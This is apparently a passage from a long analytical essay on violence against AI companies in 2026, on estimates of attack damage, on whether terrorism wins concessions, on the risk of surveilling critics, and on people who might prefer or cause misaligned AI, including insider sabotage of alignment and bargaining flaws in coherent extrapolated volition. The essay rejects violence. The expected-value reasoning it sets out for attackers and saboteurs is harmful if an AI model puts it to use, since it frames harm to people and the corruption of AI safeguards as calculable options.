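The attacks of 2026 are weak evidence that tighter security has begun to displace attacks onto easier targets. The shooting at Gibson's house came before the firebombing at Altman's, so tighter security around Altman can't explain why Gibson was targeted. The gunman apparently wanted to punish a local decision, and Gibson was the obvious local target. BetaKit's *Has the AI “techlash” reached Canada?* reports that vandals in Montreal twice damaged an automated bakery and sprayed "action anti tech" on it. A bakery is an easier target than a data centre, but nothing shows that the vandals had considered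 a data centre first.

If attackers do move to other targets, their attacks become more widespread but less effective against AI. Frightening a councillor or breaking a bakery's window disrupts the training of a powerful model much less than damaging the computers that train it.

### How much damage attackers can do

Veilleux-Lepage collects figures from earlier attacks on technology and industry, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

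| Attack or campaign | Date | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites, English textile workers | First three months of the 1811 campaign | Nearly 1,000 knitting frames |
| Earth Liberation Front, radical environmentalists | 1996–2002 | Over $43 million, from at least 600 crimes |
| Metcalf electrical substation, California | April 2013 | Over $15 million |
| Attacks on British 5G phone masts | 2020 | About 90 masts |
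| Palestine Action at RAF Brize Norton | June 2025 | About £7 million |
| Fire at a Kimberly-Clark warehouse, California | April 2026 | About $500 million |

The Earth Liberation Front's crimes caused an average of about $72,000 of damage each. Cleanview expects the data centres started in 2026 to cost roughly $1 trillion. Destroying 0.1% of that value would take about 14,000 attacks of average size, or roughly half as many after adjusting for inflation, which is still more than ten times the Earth Liberation Front's total. Lawful opponents helped to cancel projects worth $260 billion in nine months, by Heatmap's count.

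A low average does not rule out a rare disaster, as the warehouse fire shows. Prosecutors allege that one worker, angry about his wages, started it from inside. He did not mention AI. The case shows that a single person with access can do far more harm than most organised campaigns, although a data centre contains much less fuel than a warehouse full of paper goods and usually has better fire protection.

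Even destroying a data centre might not delay AI for long. If the site held 5% of a developer's computing power, and that developer's total normally doubled every year, losing the site would put the developer about four weeks behind schedule. A power cut like Berlin's would matter even less. If it stopped a site with a tenth of the developer's computing power for five days, the developer would lose half a day of its total computing. Backup generators could reduce that loss, and the developer could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy.

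Damage to a site that hosts most of one training run would cause a longer delay. But Iran needed military drones for its strikes on Amazon's data centres, which disabled facilities for more than half a year. No non-state group has shown that it could do comparable damage to a guarded AI site. Attacks on the wider electricity grid are more common. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count of 163 in the United States in 2022, 77% more than the year before. The data-centre boom continued despite these attacks.

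Killing an executive would be a terrible crime, and it would probably not stop a company's research, because thousands of people at several companies know how to build AI models. The executive's colleagues might also become more determined or more secretive.

Fear may be the attackers' most effective tool. Animal-rights extremists used bombs and threats against scientists from the 1980s to the 2000s, and Veilleux-Lepage reports that several left their field. A campaign that frightened a few hundred AI researchers into leaving could hurt a developer more than arson would. It could also drive away safety researchers, who often work in the same offices. A threat might also change a local official's vote, though a developer turned away by one town can often build in another.

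### Whether violence wins concessions

Violence might still affect AI if it persuaded companies or governments to give way. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organisations. They achieved only 3 of their 42 policy objectives (7%). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets were especially unsuccessful. Abrahms argues that people judge a group's aims by its methods, so if it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society and see no point in compromising.

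Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) found a less comforting result. In African civil wars between 1989 and 2010, governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels, and made them more concessions, when the rebels carried out more terrorist attacks. The two studies measure different outcomes, since rebels can get a government to negotiate without achieving their aims.

The rebels Thomas studied had armies and leaders who could order a ceasefire. Violent opponents of AI have neither, so it is hard to see how anyone could make a deal with them. If OpenAI had offered a concession after the April firebombing, nobody could have promised that the attacks would stop, and the concession might have encouraged the next attacker. Abrahms's pessimistic result is therefore the better guide to AI, although the groups he studied were also much larger and better organised than anyone who has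 attacked an AI company.

Machine-breaking has worked somewhat better. During the Swing Riots of 1830, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines that threatened their winter jobs. Veilleux-Lepage cites research finding that the riots substantially delayed the spread of the machines in the affected counties. But a farmer could easily decide that a threshing machine was not worth the trouble, whereas an AI company with billions of dollars at stake has much more reason to pay for guards and can move its work elsewhere.

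Another dispute is whether a movement's radical flank, meaning its more extreme part, helps moderates by making them look reasonable or harms them by making the whole movement look dangerous. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this question with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence.

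That is evidence for the first view, but participants read descriptions that clearly separated the two groups. In a real dispute, companies and politicians have reasons to blur that difference. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) found no consistent effect of armed groups on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded between 1900 and 2006. However, armed groups tended to reduce participation, which made success less likely. Those campaigns mostly sought to overthrow governments or end occupations, so the comparison with AI is loose.

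A movement can have a radical flank without violence. Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, interrupts conferences and dinners where technology executives speak. Other AI campaigns have rejected such tactics, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. In 2018, Greenpeace France crashed a drone into a building at a nuclear plant to expose the plant's poor security, and a parliamentary inquiry criticised the security failings within days. Such a stunt can draw attention to a weakness without making officials fear for their lives.

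Violence also attracts some public sympathy. After Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was killed in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. That is alarming and might encourage imitators. But a politician who gave in to murder would probably lose more support than they gained, so sympathy from young voters is unlikely to produce concessions.

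### Why fear of extinction is not a bid to choose an AI's values

Someone who attacks an AI company out of fear of extinction wants to make misaligned AI less likely. They are trying to stop the project, and may not care whose values the AI would have followed.

Suppose a man thinks an AI project has a 90% chance of ending in disaster, and his enmity towards the company building it is 0.7 on the enmity scale. By the calculation used for a state judging a rival's project, the project is worth 0.03 to him (0.1 × 0.3). If the company adopted all his values, his enmity would fall to zero, but the project would still be worth only 0.1. If he values the present world at 0.5, he would still want to stop the project unless he came to think the chance of disaster was below 50%.

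A developer therefore can't satisfy such a person by offering him influence over an AI's values. Better evidence that the AI is safe might help, and so might a believable promise to stop developing it if the evidence suggests it isn't.

The document that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama shows how an attacker might try to make threats believable. Its first part was titled "Your Last Warning". According to the federal complaint, the author wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example to prove that he was sincere. A large personal sacrifice can be good evidence of commitment, but an attacker in jail can't carry out another threat. The example could affect companies only if other people followed it, and they would have to decide for themselves to risk prison.

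The size of the imagined danger can also distort an attacker's reasoning. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would save 80 lives on average. Someone might conclude that almost any crime would be justified if it slowed AI even slightly. But by the same calculation, the crime would be wrong if it made extinction slightly more likely. An attack could do that by discrediting people who campaign for safety rules, driving safety researchers out of the field, or making companies too secretive for outsiders to inspect. An attacker has no good way to know whether the attack would reduce the risk overall, but it would certainly harm its victims. Most people would also deny that a tiny change in a distant risk could justify murder.

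Other attackers have had different aims. The Vulkangruppe objects to energy use and to what it sees as authoritarian technology, and whoever shot at Gibson's door left a demand about data centres. Neither seems to want a misaligned AI or an AI that adopts their values.

### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. Veilleux-Lepage makes a more detailed case for concern about rhetoric. Writing on AI safety often describes a catastrophic harm, says which companies are responsible and argues that governments have failed to control them. A reader who accepts all of this needs only one more belief to justify violence: that no lawful way to stop AI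 remains. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign against modern technology, drew on fairly obscure academic books, whereas today's warnings about AI appear in testimony to the US Senate and in statements by the heads of AI companies.

The last point also shows why it is difficult to blame campaigners alone. According to Formosa Deportiva, Anthropic told investors in autumn 2026 that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". If the danger is real, people who know about it have a duty to say so, and the public can't demand protection if they stay silent. A false or exaggerated warning is easier to criticise, but one violent reader doesn't show that a warning is false.

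Moreno-Gama had taken part in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful models. Fox 11 reports that he was active there two years before the attack. It is not known what led to his alleged decision to use violence. PauseAI banned him from the forum and condemned the attack, saying that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for" (Artvoice, *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List*, 2026). His lawyer says he had publicly argued for peaceful measures.

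In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a group known for blockading OpenAI's offices. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence.

Such statements are easy to make, and a group that secretly approved of violence would have reason to make them too. But these campaigns also have a practical reason to oppose violence, because violence by a supporter could destroy their chance of winning over legislators. The campaigns also give frightened people something lawful to do. According to Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose to 681 in the week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some of those people might otherwise have felt that nothing could be done.

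Extinction warnings probably influence a few people's choice of target. It is much less clear that fewer warnings would mean less violence, since the Berlin arson and the Gibson shooting had other apparent motives. Campaigners can still reduce the risk of violence without understating the danger they see in AI. They can describe lawful ways to act, and avoid claiming that only force can stop AI or that particular employees deserve to suffer.

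### The danger of treating critics as suspects

Police have good reasons to investigate threats. After finding the list of names in April, authorities warned the people on it. But US security agencies may be monitoring much more than threats. Homeland Security News Wire's *DHS Sued for the Truth About Its “Domestic Terrorism Watchlist”* summarises a WIRED investigation based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished government documents. Federal agencies and local intelligence centres were tracking "anti-tech violent extremism", and their reports included peaceful protesters and critics of data centres.

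Screening a large population for rare attackers produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a million people criticise AI online and five of them would ever attack anyone. A screening method that caught four of those five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would still flag about 10,000 harmless people. A real method would almost certainly be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' study of anti-AI forums suggests that angry language would also be a poor way to choose suspects.

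Veilleux-Lepage warns that such surveillance could cause some of the violence it aims to prevent. People who learn they are on a watchlist for attending a council meeting may reasonably conclude that lawful opposition is no longer safe. He cites Dieter Rucht, who compared anti-nuclear movements and found that governments that talked to opponents early and offered concessions avoided the worst escalation. At Creys-Malville in France in 1977, police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 others, and parts of a peaceful movement turned to sabotage.

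These comparisons can't fully separate cause from effect, because governments may also respond more harshly to movements that are already becoming violent. But talking to peaceful critics wastes little even if they would never have become violent, while treating them as terrorists punishes people who have done nothing wrong.

According to Exame, McCabe's study recommends watching for more specific signs, such as attackers copying one another's methods, organised groups endorsing violence, or a spreading belief that protest and elections cannot work. It also recommends protecting vulnerable people and buildings while keeping political channels open. Governments can make concessions to peaceful critics without rewarding violence if they make them on the merits and would have made them without an attack. For example, campaigners could learn from an independent safety inspection how dangerous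 a model is, and the inspection would be worth having even if there had been no attacks.

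## People whom shared ruin would not deter

The prospect of a misaligned AI can't deter someone who would prefer that outcome to a rival's success. Such a person is above 1 on the enmity scale. Some of these people want human extinction or something close to it. Others dread extinction but think a rival's AI, or any AI under human control, would be even worse. A developer might win over people who dread its AI by changing the AI, but it has nothing to offer people who want extinction.

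Torres (2016) asks in *Agential Risks* who would press a doomsday button if everybody had one. To want extinction, a person must be willing to die and must also want everyone else to die. Most terrorists do not want extinction because their goals require people to exist. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity, as Torres notes in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016). States generally do not want extinction either, since they want to survive.

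Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, but they did not attack anyone else. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war, but expected its own members to survive. Torres later distinguished extinction from three lesser goals in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023): killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation and setting off global violence. Many dangerous people have only one of these lesser goals, so a threat to "destroy the world" may mean something well short of extinction.

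### Who might prefer ruin

Some people want extinction because they think it would end suffering. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and in 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view seems to require killing everyone painlessly. When they wrote *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had openly adopted the strong version of this view. Some radical environmentalists want people to disappear so that other species can recover. The best-known group with this aim, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, rejects violence and coercion.

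Apocalyptic believers think a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Most wait for God or some other power to end it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman see danger only in those who think they must help end it. Such people often expect a chosen few to survive, so they wouldn't see the ruin as shared.

A few people welcome the idea that AI might replace humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. This view doesn't imply a wish to kill anyone, but someone who held it strongly might object to alignment because it keeps AI under human control.

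Finally, some people might hate a rival so much that they would accept ruin to stop it. Suppose a group has an enmity of 1.2, so its rival's aligned AI is worth −0.2 to it. Misaligning that AI would improve the outcome by 0.2, but if the group values the present world at 0.5, stopping the AI would improve the outcome by 0.7. The group would therefore choose misalignment only if it were at least 3.5 times as likely to work as stopping the AI.

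Punishment can also deter such a group, and prison might be enough. If its attempt to misalign the AI had a 10% chance of success, the attempt would be worth 0.02 before counting any penalty. A penalty of 0.03 for failure would lower that value by 0.027 on average, so the attempt would no longer be worthwhile.

### What a misaligned AI would give them

Torres recommends studying which people would want to use which technologies, since a weapon that serves one goal may undermine another. A misaligned AI would suit almost none of the people described above, because nobody can choose what it will do.

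| Who | What they want | How a misaligned AI could disappoint them |
|---|---|---|
| People who want extinction to end suffering | No more suffering | It creates new minds that suffer |
| Radical environmentalists | A living planet without people | It uses up the rest of nature too |
| Apocalyptic believers | A new world for the faithful | It kills the faithful |
| People who welcome AI successors | Successors whose lives are worth living | It fills space with smiley faces |
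| People who hate a rival | The rival's defeat | It destroys their own side as well |

Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries. Its plan required a habitable planet, which an AI with random goals might not leave.

Anyone who understands misalignment well enough to cause it deliberately is fairly likely to understand that they can't control the result. But someone in despair might not care about the details, and someone who welcomes AI successors might assume that any superintelligence would have a worthwhile life.

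### Fearing aligned AI more than extinction

The most developed argument for preferring misaligned AI comes from concern about suffering. *The case against AI alignment*, a forum post, accepts that powerful AI is coming within decades, that alignment is difficult and that a misaligned AI would probably kill everyone. It still opposes developing alignment techniques, because somebody could use them to make an AI that tortures people on an enormous scale, and it considers most of the people who might get control of such an AI "the wrong hands".

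The argument depends on the claim that people hate their enemies, and that many who tell someone to "burn in hell" believe in hell and mean it. An AI that faithfully served human values would therefore serve those hatreds too, which would give it a reason to keep its victims alive that an AI that wanted only paperclips would lack.

The argument holds even if the chance of torture is small, provided the torture is bad enough. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future is worth 1 and a future of vast suffering is worth −100. An aligned AI is then worse than extinction if it has more than about a 1% chance of leading to vast suffering. If vast suffering were worth −1 instead, the chance would have to exceed 50%. So two people who agree about how cruel humans are could still disagree about alignment if they disagree about how much worse than death a life can be.

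A commenter on *The case against AI alignment* replies that people rarely want extreme torture, even for their enemies. The commenter adds that most people would keep supporting laws against it, partly because they could otherwise become victims, and that better monitoring would make those laws easier to enforce.

That is reassuring about ordinary people, but no law would restrain someone who controlled a dominant AI. Another forum post, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, argues that people who reach power are often unusually ruthless, and that even ordinary people have no coherent wishes for the distant future and might invent something worse than annihilation if they had to choose one. This seems too pessimistic. Many rulers have tortured opponents, but often to stay in power, and someone with a dominant AI wouldn't need torture for that. Rulers who enjoy cruelty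 for its own sake are presumably rarer, though not rare enough to ignore if the outcome is as bad as −100.

Another reply is that people would give up their hatreds if they knew more and thought for longer, so an AI that followed their extrapolated wishes would not act on those hatreds. This is plausible for many people. But whoever controls the AI would first have to choose to have it follow extrapolated wishes, and someone who enjoys hating their enemies has little reason to do that.

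The best reply is that sabotage might only partly work, leaving an AI that cares enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to treat them well. Suppose an aligned AI has a 2% chance of causing vast suffering. With the numbers above, it is worth −1.02, and the post's author would prefer extinction. But if sabotage had more than about a 1% chance of producing a half-aligned AI that caused the same suffering, it would be worse than leaving the AI alone, even if it otherwise led to quick extinction. Nobody knows how to damage an AI's values precisely enough to rule that out.

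Sabotage would also discredit people who worry about extreme suffering. According to the commenter, most people who focus on preventing such suffering accept arguments like this and avoid working against alignment, and some of them work on alignment themselves.

They could also bargain for a reliable ban on torture, which a developer could easily agree to because most people would lose almost nothing by it. If the ban cut the chance of vast suffering from 2% to 0.5%, they would value the aligned AI at about 0.5, well above extinction. They would still need a way to check that the ban worked, and they would have good reason to oppose any project that refused one.

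### How many people might want this

No known survey has measured how many people say they would sabotage an AI's alignment, or how many would prefer human extinction to a rival's success. The best-known figure is a guess from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom refers to people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves as the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

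Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of people die, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half and stays that way for over a decade, which is a lower bar than extinction. His apocalyptic residual could therefore include people like Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted industrial society to collapse but didn't want everyone to die. Presumably fewer people would welcome a misaligned AI.

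Surveys of apocalyptic belief do not measure how many people would try to bring about the end of the world. Torres cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41% of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have tried to bring the end closer.

Bostrom argues that for some technologies even a tiny residual would be too large. If anybody could destroy a city with household materials, the threat of punishment would not protect civilisation, even if the police caught every attacker. He thinks halving the number of attackers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range spans five factors of ten, and a halving is only about 0.3 of one, so the risk falls by about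 six percentage points. Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, is more hopeful about shrinking the residual and recommends deradicalisation.

So far, few people have access to the training of powerful AI. Suppose 10,000 people worldwide could seriously corrupt a leading model. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that at least one did would be about 1%, and halving the residual would halve that chance. Bostrom likewise thinks that screening staff could help while a dangerous technology is confined to a few laboratories.

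However, people who think constantly about the end of the world may be more likely to seek jobs in AI. If they were a hundred times as common among those 10,000 people as in the general population, the chance of there being at least one would rise to 63%. Most employees who worry about extinction want to prevent it, so a company that screened out everyone who talked about extinction would lose many of its safety researchers.

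### What happened when people acted

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to combining a wish to end the world with the means to try. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. After losing a parliamentary election, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands and killed 13 people according to Kallenborn and Ackerman, or 12 according to Torres.

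Aum had money, trained scientists and thousands of followers, so its failure to do more damage is encouraging. But its members expected to survive. A developer's warning of shared ruin would therefore not have deterred them, and their case is weak evidence about people who would accept ruin for themselves.

The bombing in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was closer to a rejection of human life as such. A 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic. He left writings and recordings objecting to bringing people into the world without their consent. The blast killed him and injured four other people, but the clinic's stored embryos survived. The FBI treated the bombing as terrorism. Federal prosecutors charged another man with supplying the bomber with chemicals, but that man died in custody before trial.

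If the bomber wanted humanity to end, his attack did nothing to bring that about. He was willing to die, as Torres looks for, but had very little capacity. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest why people rarely have both. Among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to destroy the world, but doing so currently takes a group with advanced skills, and all its members would have to share that wish. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will cause human extinction in the near to medium term.

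They also describe an easier method than a direct attack, the "existential spoiler", which stops other people from preventing a disaster. One of their examples is removing the safeguards on a superintelligence. They think many terrorist groups could find the skills to do this, but it would lead to disaster only if the danger were imminent and nobody had time to repair the damage. A saboteur would therefore need access to the right system at the right moment, which a trusted insider is more likely to have than someone like the Palm Springs bomber.

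Accidents may be a greater danger than such insiders. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button. The chance that at least one of them presses it in a given decade is over 99%.

### How 1% of people could take nearly everything

People with almost no ability to sabotage an AI could still gain great influence over its values if its designers used the wrong bargaining rule. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) gives the example of five people, one of them a sadist, who are deciding between cake and spanking. If they fail to agree, one of the five is chosen at random to decide. If cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −4, they each face an 80% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of −4, which averages zero. They would therefore be no worse off if they gave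 the sadist all the cake in return for a promise not to spank anyone.

Cederborg found this problem in a version of coherent extrapolated volition. In that version, a delegate represents each person's extrapolated wishes in an imaginary parliament. The delegates must bargain as though the AI will settle the vote by lottery, although it never does. Bostrom had suggested such a parliament in 2009 to help a person who is unsure which moral theory is right.

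The lottery is meant to protect minorities, but it also protects spoilants, who truly prefer outcomes that others find terrible. Suppose 1% of people are spoilants who would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, and that any other winner would create a future worth 1. If bargaining fails, everyone else can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99% would therefore prefer a deal that gave the spoilants all the resources in the universe in exchange for leaving everyone else alone. That deal would be worth 0 to the 99%.

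The result can be even worse if the spoilants insist on hurting people. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who want the AI to punish all heretics as harshly as possible, but who would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment over a small chance of the maximum. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of people, and the maximum punishment is worth −1,000,000 to a heretic. Without a deal, heretics face a 1% chance of that punishment, which is worth about −10,000, so they would agree to a guaranteed punishment worth −5,000. If the fanatics consider this half as good as the maximum, they will agree too. The AI would then torture nearly everyone, and the victims' own delegates would have formally agreed to it.

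Having fewer fanatics doesn't solve the problem. If only one person in a million is a spoilant, the same arithmetic applies once their hell is about a million times as bad as a good future is good. Cederborg points out that a clever enough AI could probably always think of a worse one.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023, calling it more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He also wrote that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

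### Where the leverage comes from

The spoilants' threat is completely credible because they would enjoy carrying it out, but in the real world they have almost no capacity to do so. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of seizing the AI, everyone else's fallback would be 0.9999, and the others would concede almost nothing to them. The lottery raises the spoilants' chance of control from one in a million to one in a hundred, without their having to recruit an insider or break into a data centre.

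In Nash's bargaining theory, each side's fallback depends on what it can do to the other. Here, the designers choose the fallback, so they can choose a different one. The table uses the same invented values, with 1% spoilants.

| If bargaining fails | Value to everyone else | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person controls the AI | −0.01 | Spoilants can demand nearly everything |
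| Each person controls an equal share of resources and may do anything with it | −0.01 | Spoilants can use their share to build a hell |
| Each person controls an equal share but may not harm anyone | 0.99 | Somebody must define harm and enforce the rule |
| The majority decides | 1 for the majority | 51% can do anything to the other 49% |
| Nobody builds the AI | 0 | A small group with a veto can hold out for a large share |
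| Whoever would win a real struggle takes control | About 1 for the winners | Groups gain by acquiring the power to do damage |

An equal division of resources gives the same result here as a lottery, though it sounds much fairer, if spoilants can do a hundred times as much harm with a given amount of resources as other people can do good. Majority rule removes the spoilants' leverage, but Cederborg rejects it because it leaves minorities unprotected. A fallback based on real power would give very little to spoilants and a great deal to states and AI companies.

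Cederborg prefers to limit which wishes the AI considers. Under his rule, the AI ignores a wish about a person unless the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI considering it. The fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics, because the AI would ignore their wish to punish heretics.

The rule would still need careful drafting. In one of Cederborg's examples, the AI creates new minds for a heretic to love and then tortures them. Those minds aren't among the people whose wishes the AI started with, so its drafters would have to decide whether the rule protects them. The rule would also have to let the AI restrain violent people without their approval. Lawmakers routinely face such problems, but a mistake in a dominant AI's rules might be permanent.

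### Whether leaving spoilants out creates a new grievance

CEV includes everyone partly so that nobody has a reason to fight over the AI. Leaving spoilants out seems to defeat that purpose and create another excluded group. Arbital answers this complaint in its description of a fallback version of CEV, which drops the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If spoilants think it is fine to act without regard for other people, they can't consistently object when other people do the same to them. This argument may reassure the designers that the exclusion is fair, but it is unlikely to calm an angry spoilant.

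The spoilants' grievance at being excluded would matter much less than the one that inclusion was meant to remove. Real spoilants are probably few, and most have no access to an AI's training. Including them on the lottery's terms would give nearly everyone else a strong reason to stop the project. If a developer had to anger one group or the other, it should prefer to anger the spoilants.

The people in charge might apply the label too widely. Cederborg notes that many people believe heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. An AI that excluded everyone with that belief could exclude hundreds of millions of people, including some who run governments and armies. Most of them leave the punishment to God and have not asked for an AI to inflict it. Arbital's filter might also catch many ordinary people, since it is hard to know who would still care about others after gaining unlimited power.

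Excluding a wish is therefore safer than excluding a person. Under Cederborg's rule, a fanatic is protected from harm like everyone else, and his other wishes still count. He loses only the power to have the AI hurt people without their consent, which everyone else loses too. He may still feel cheated, but neighbours who share his religion and don't want to torture anyone would have no reason to take his side.
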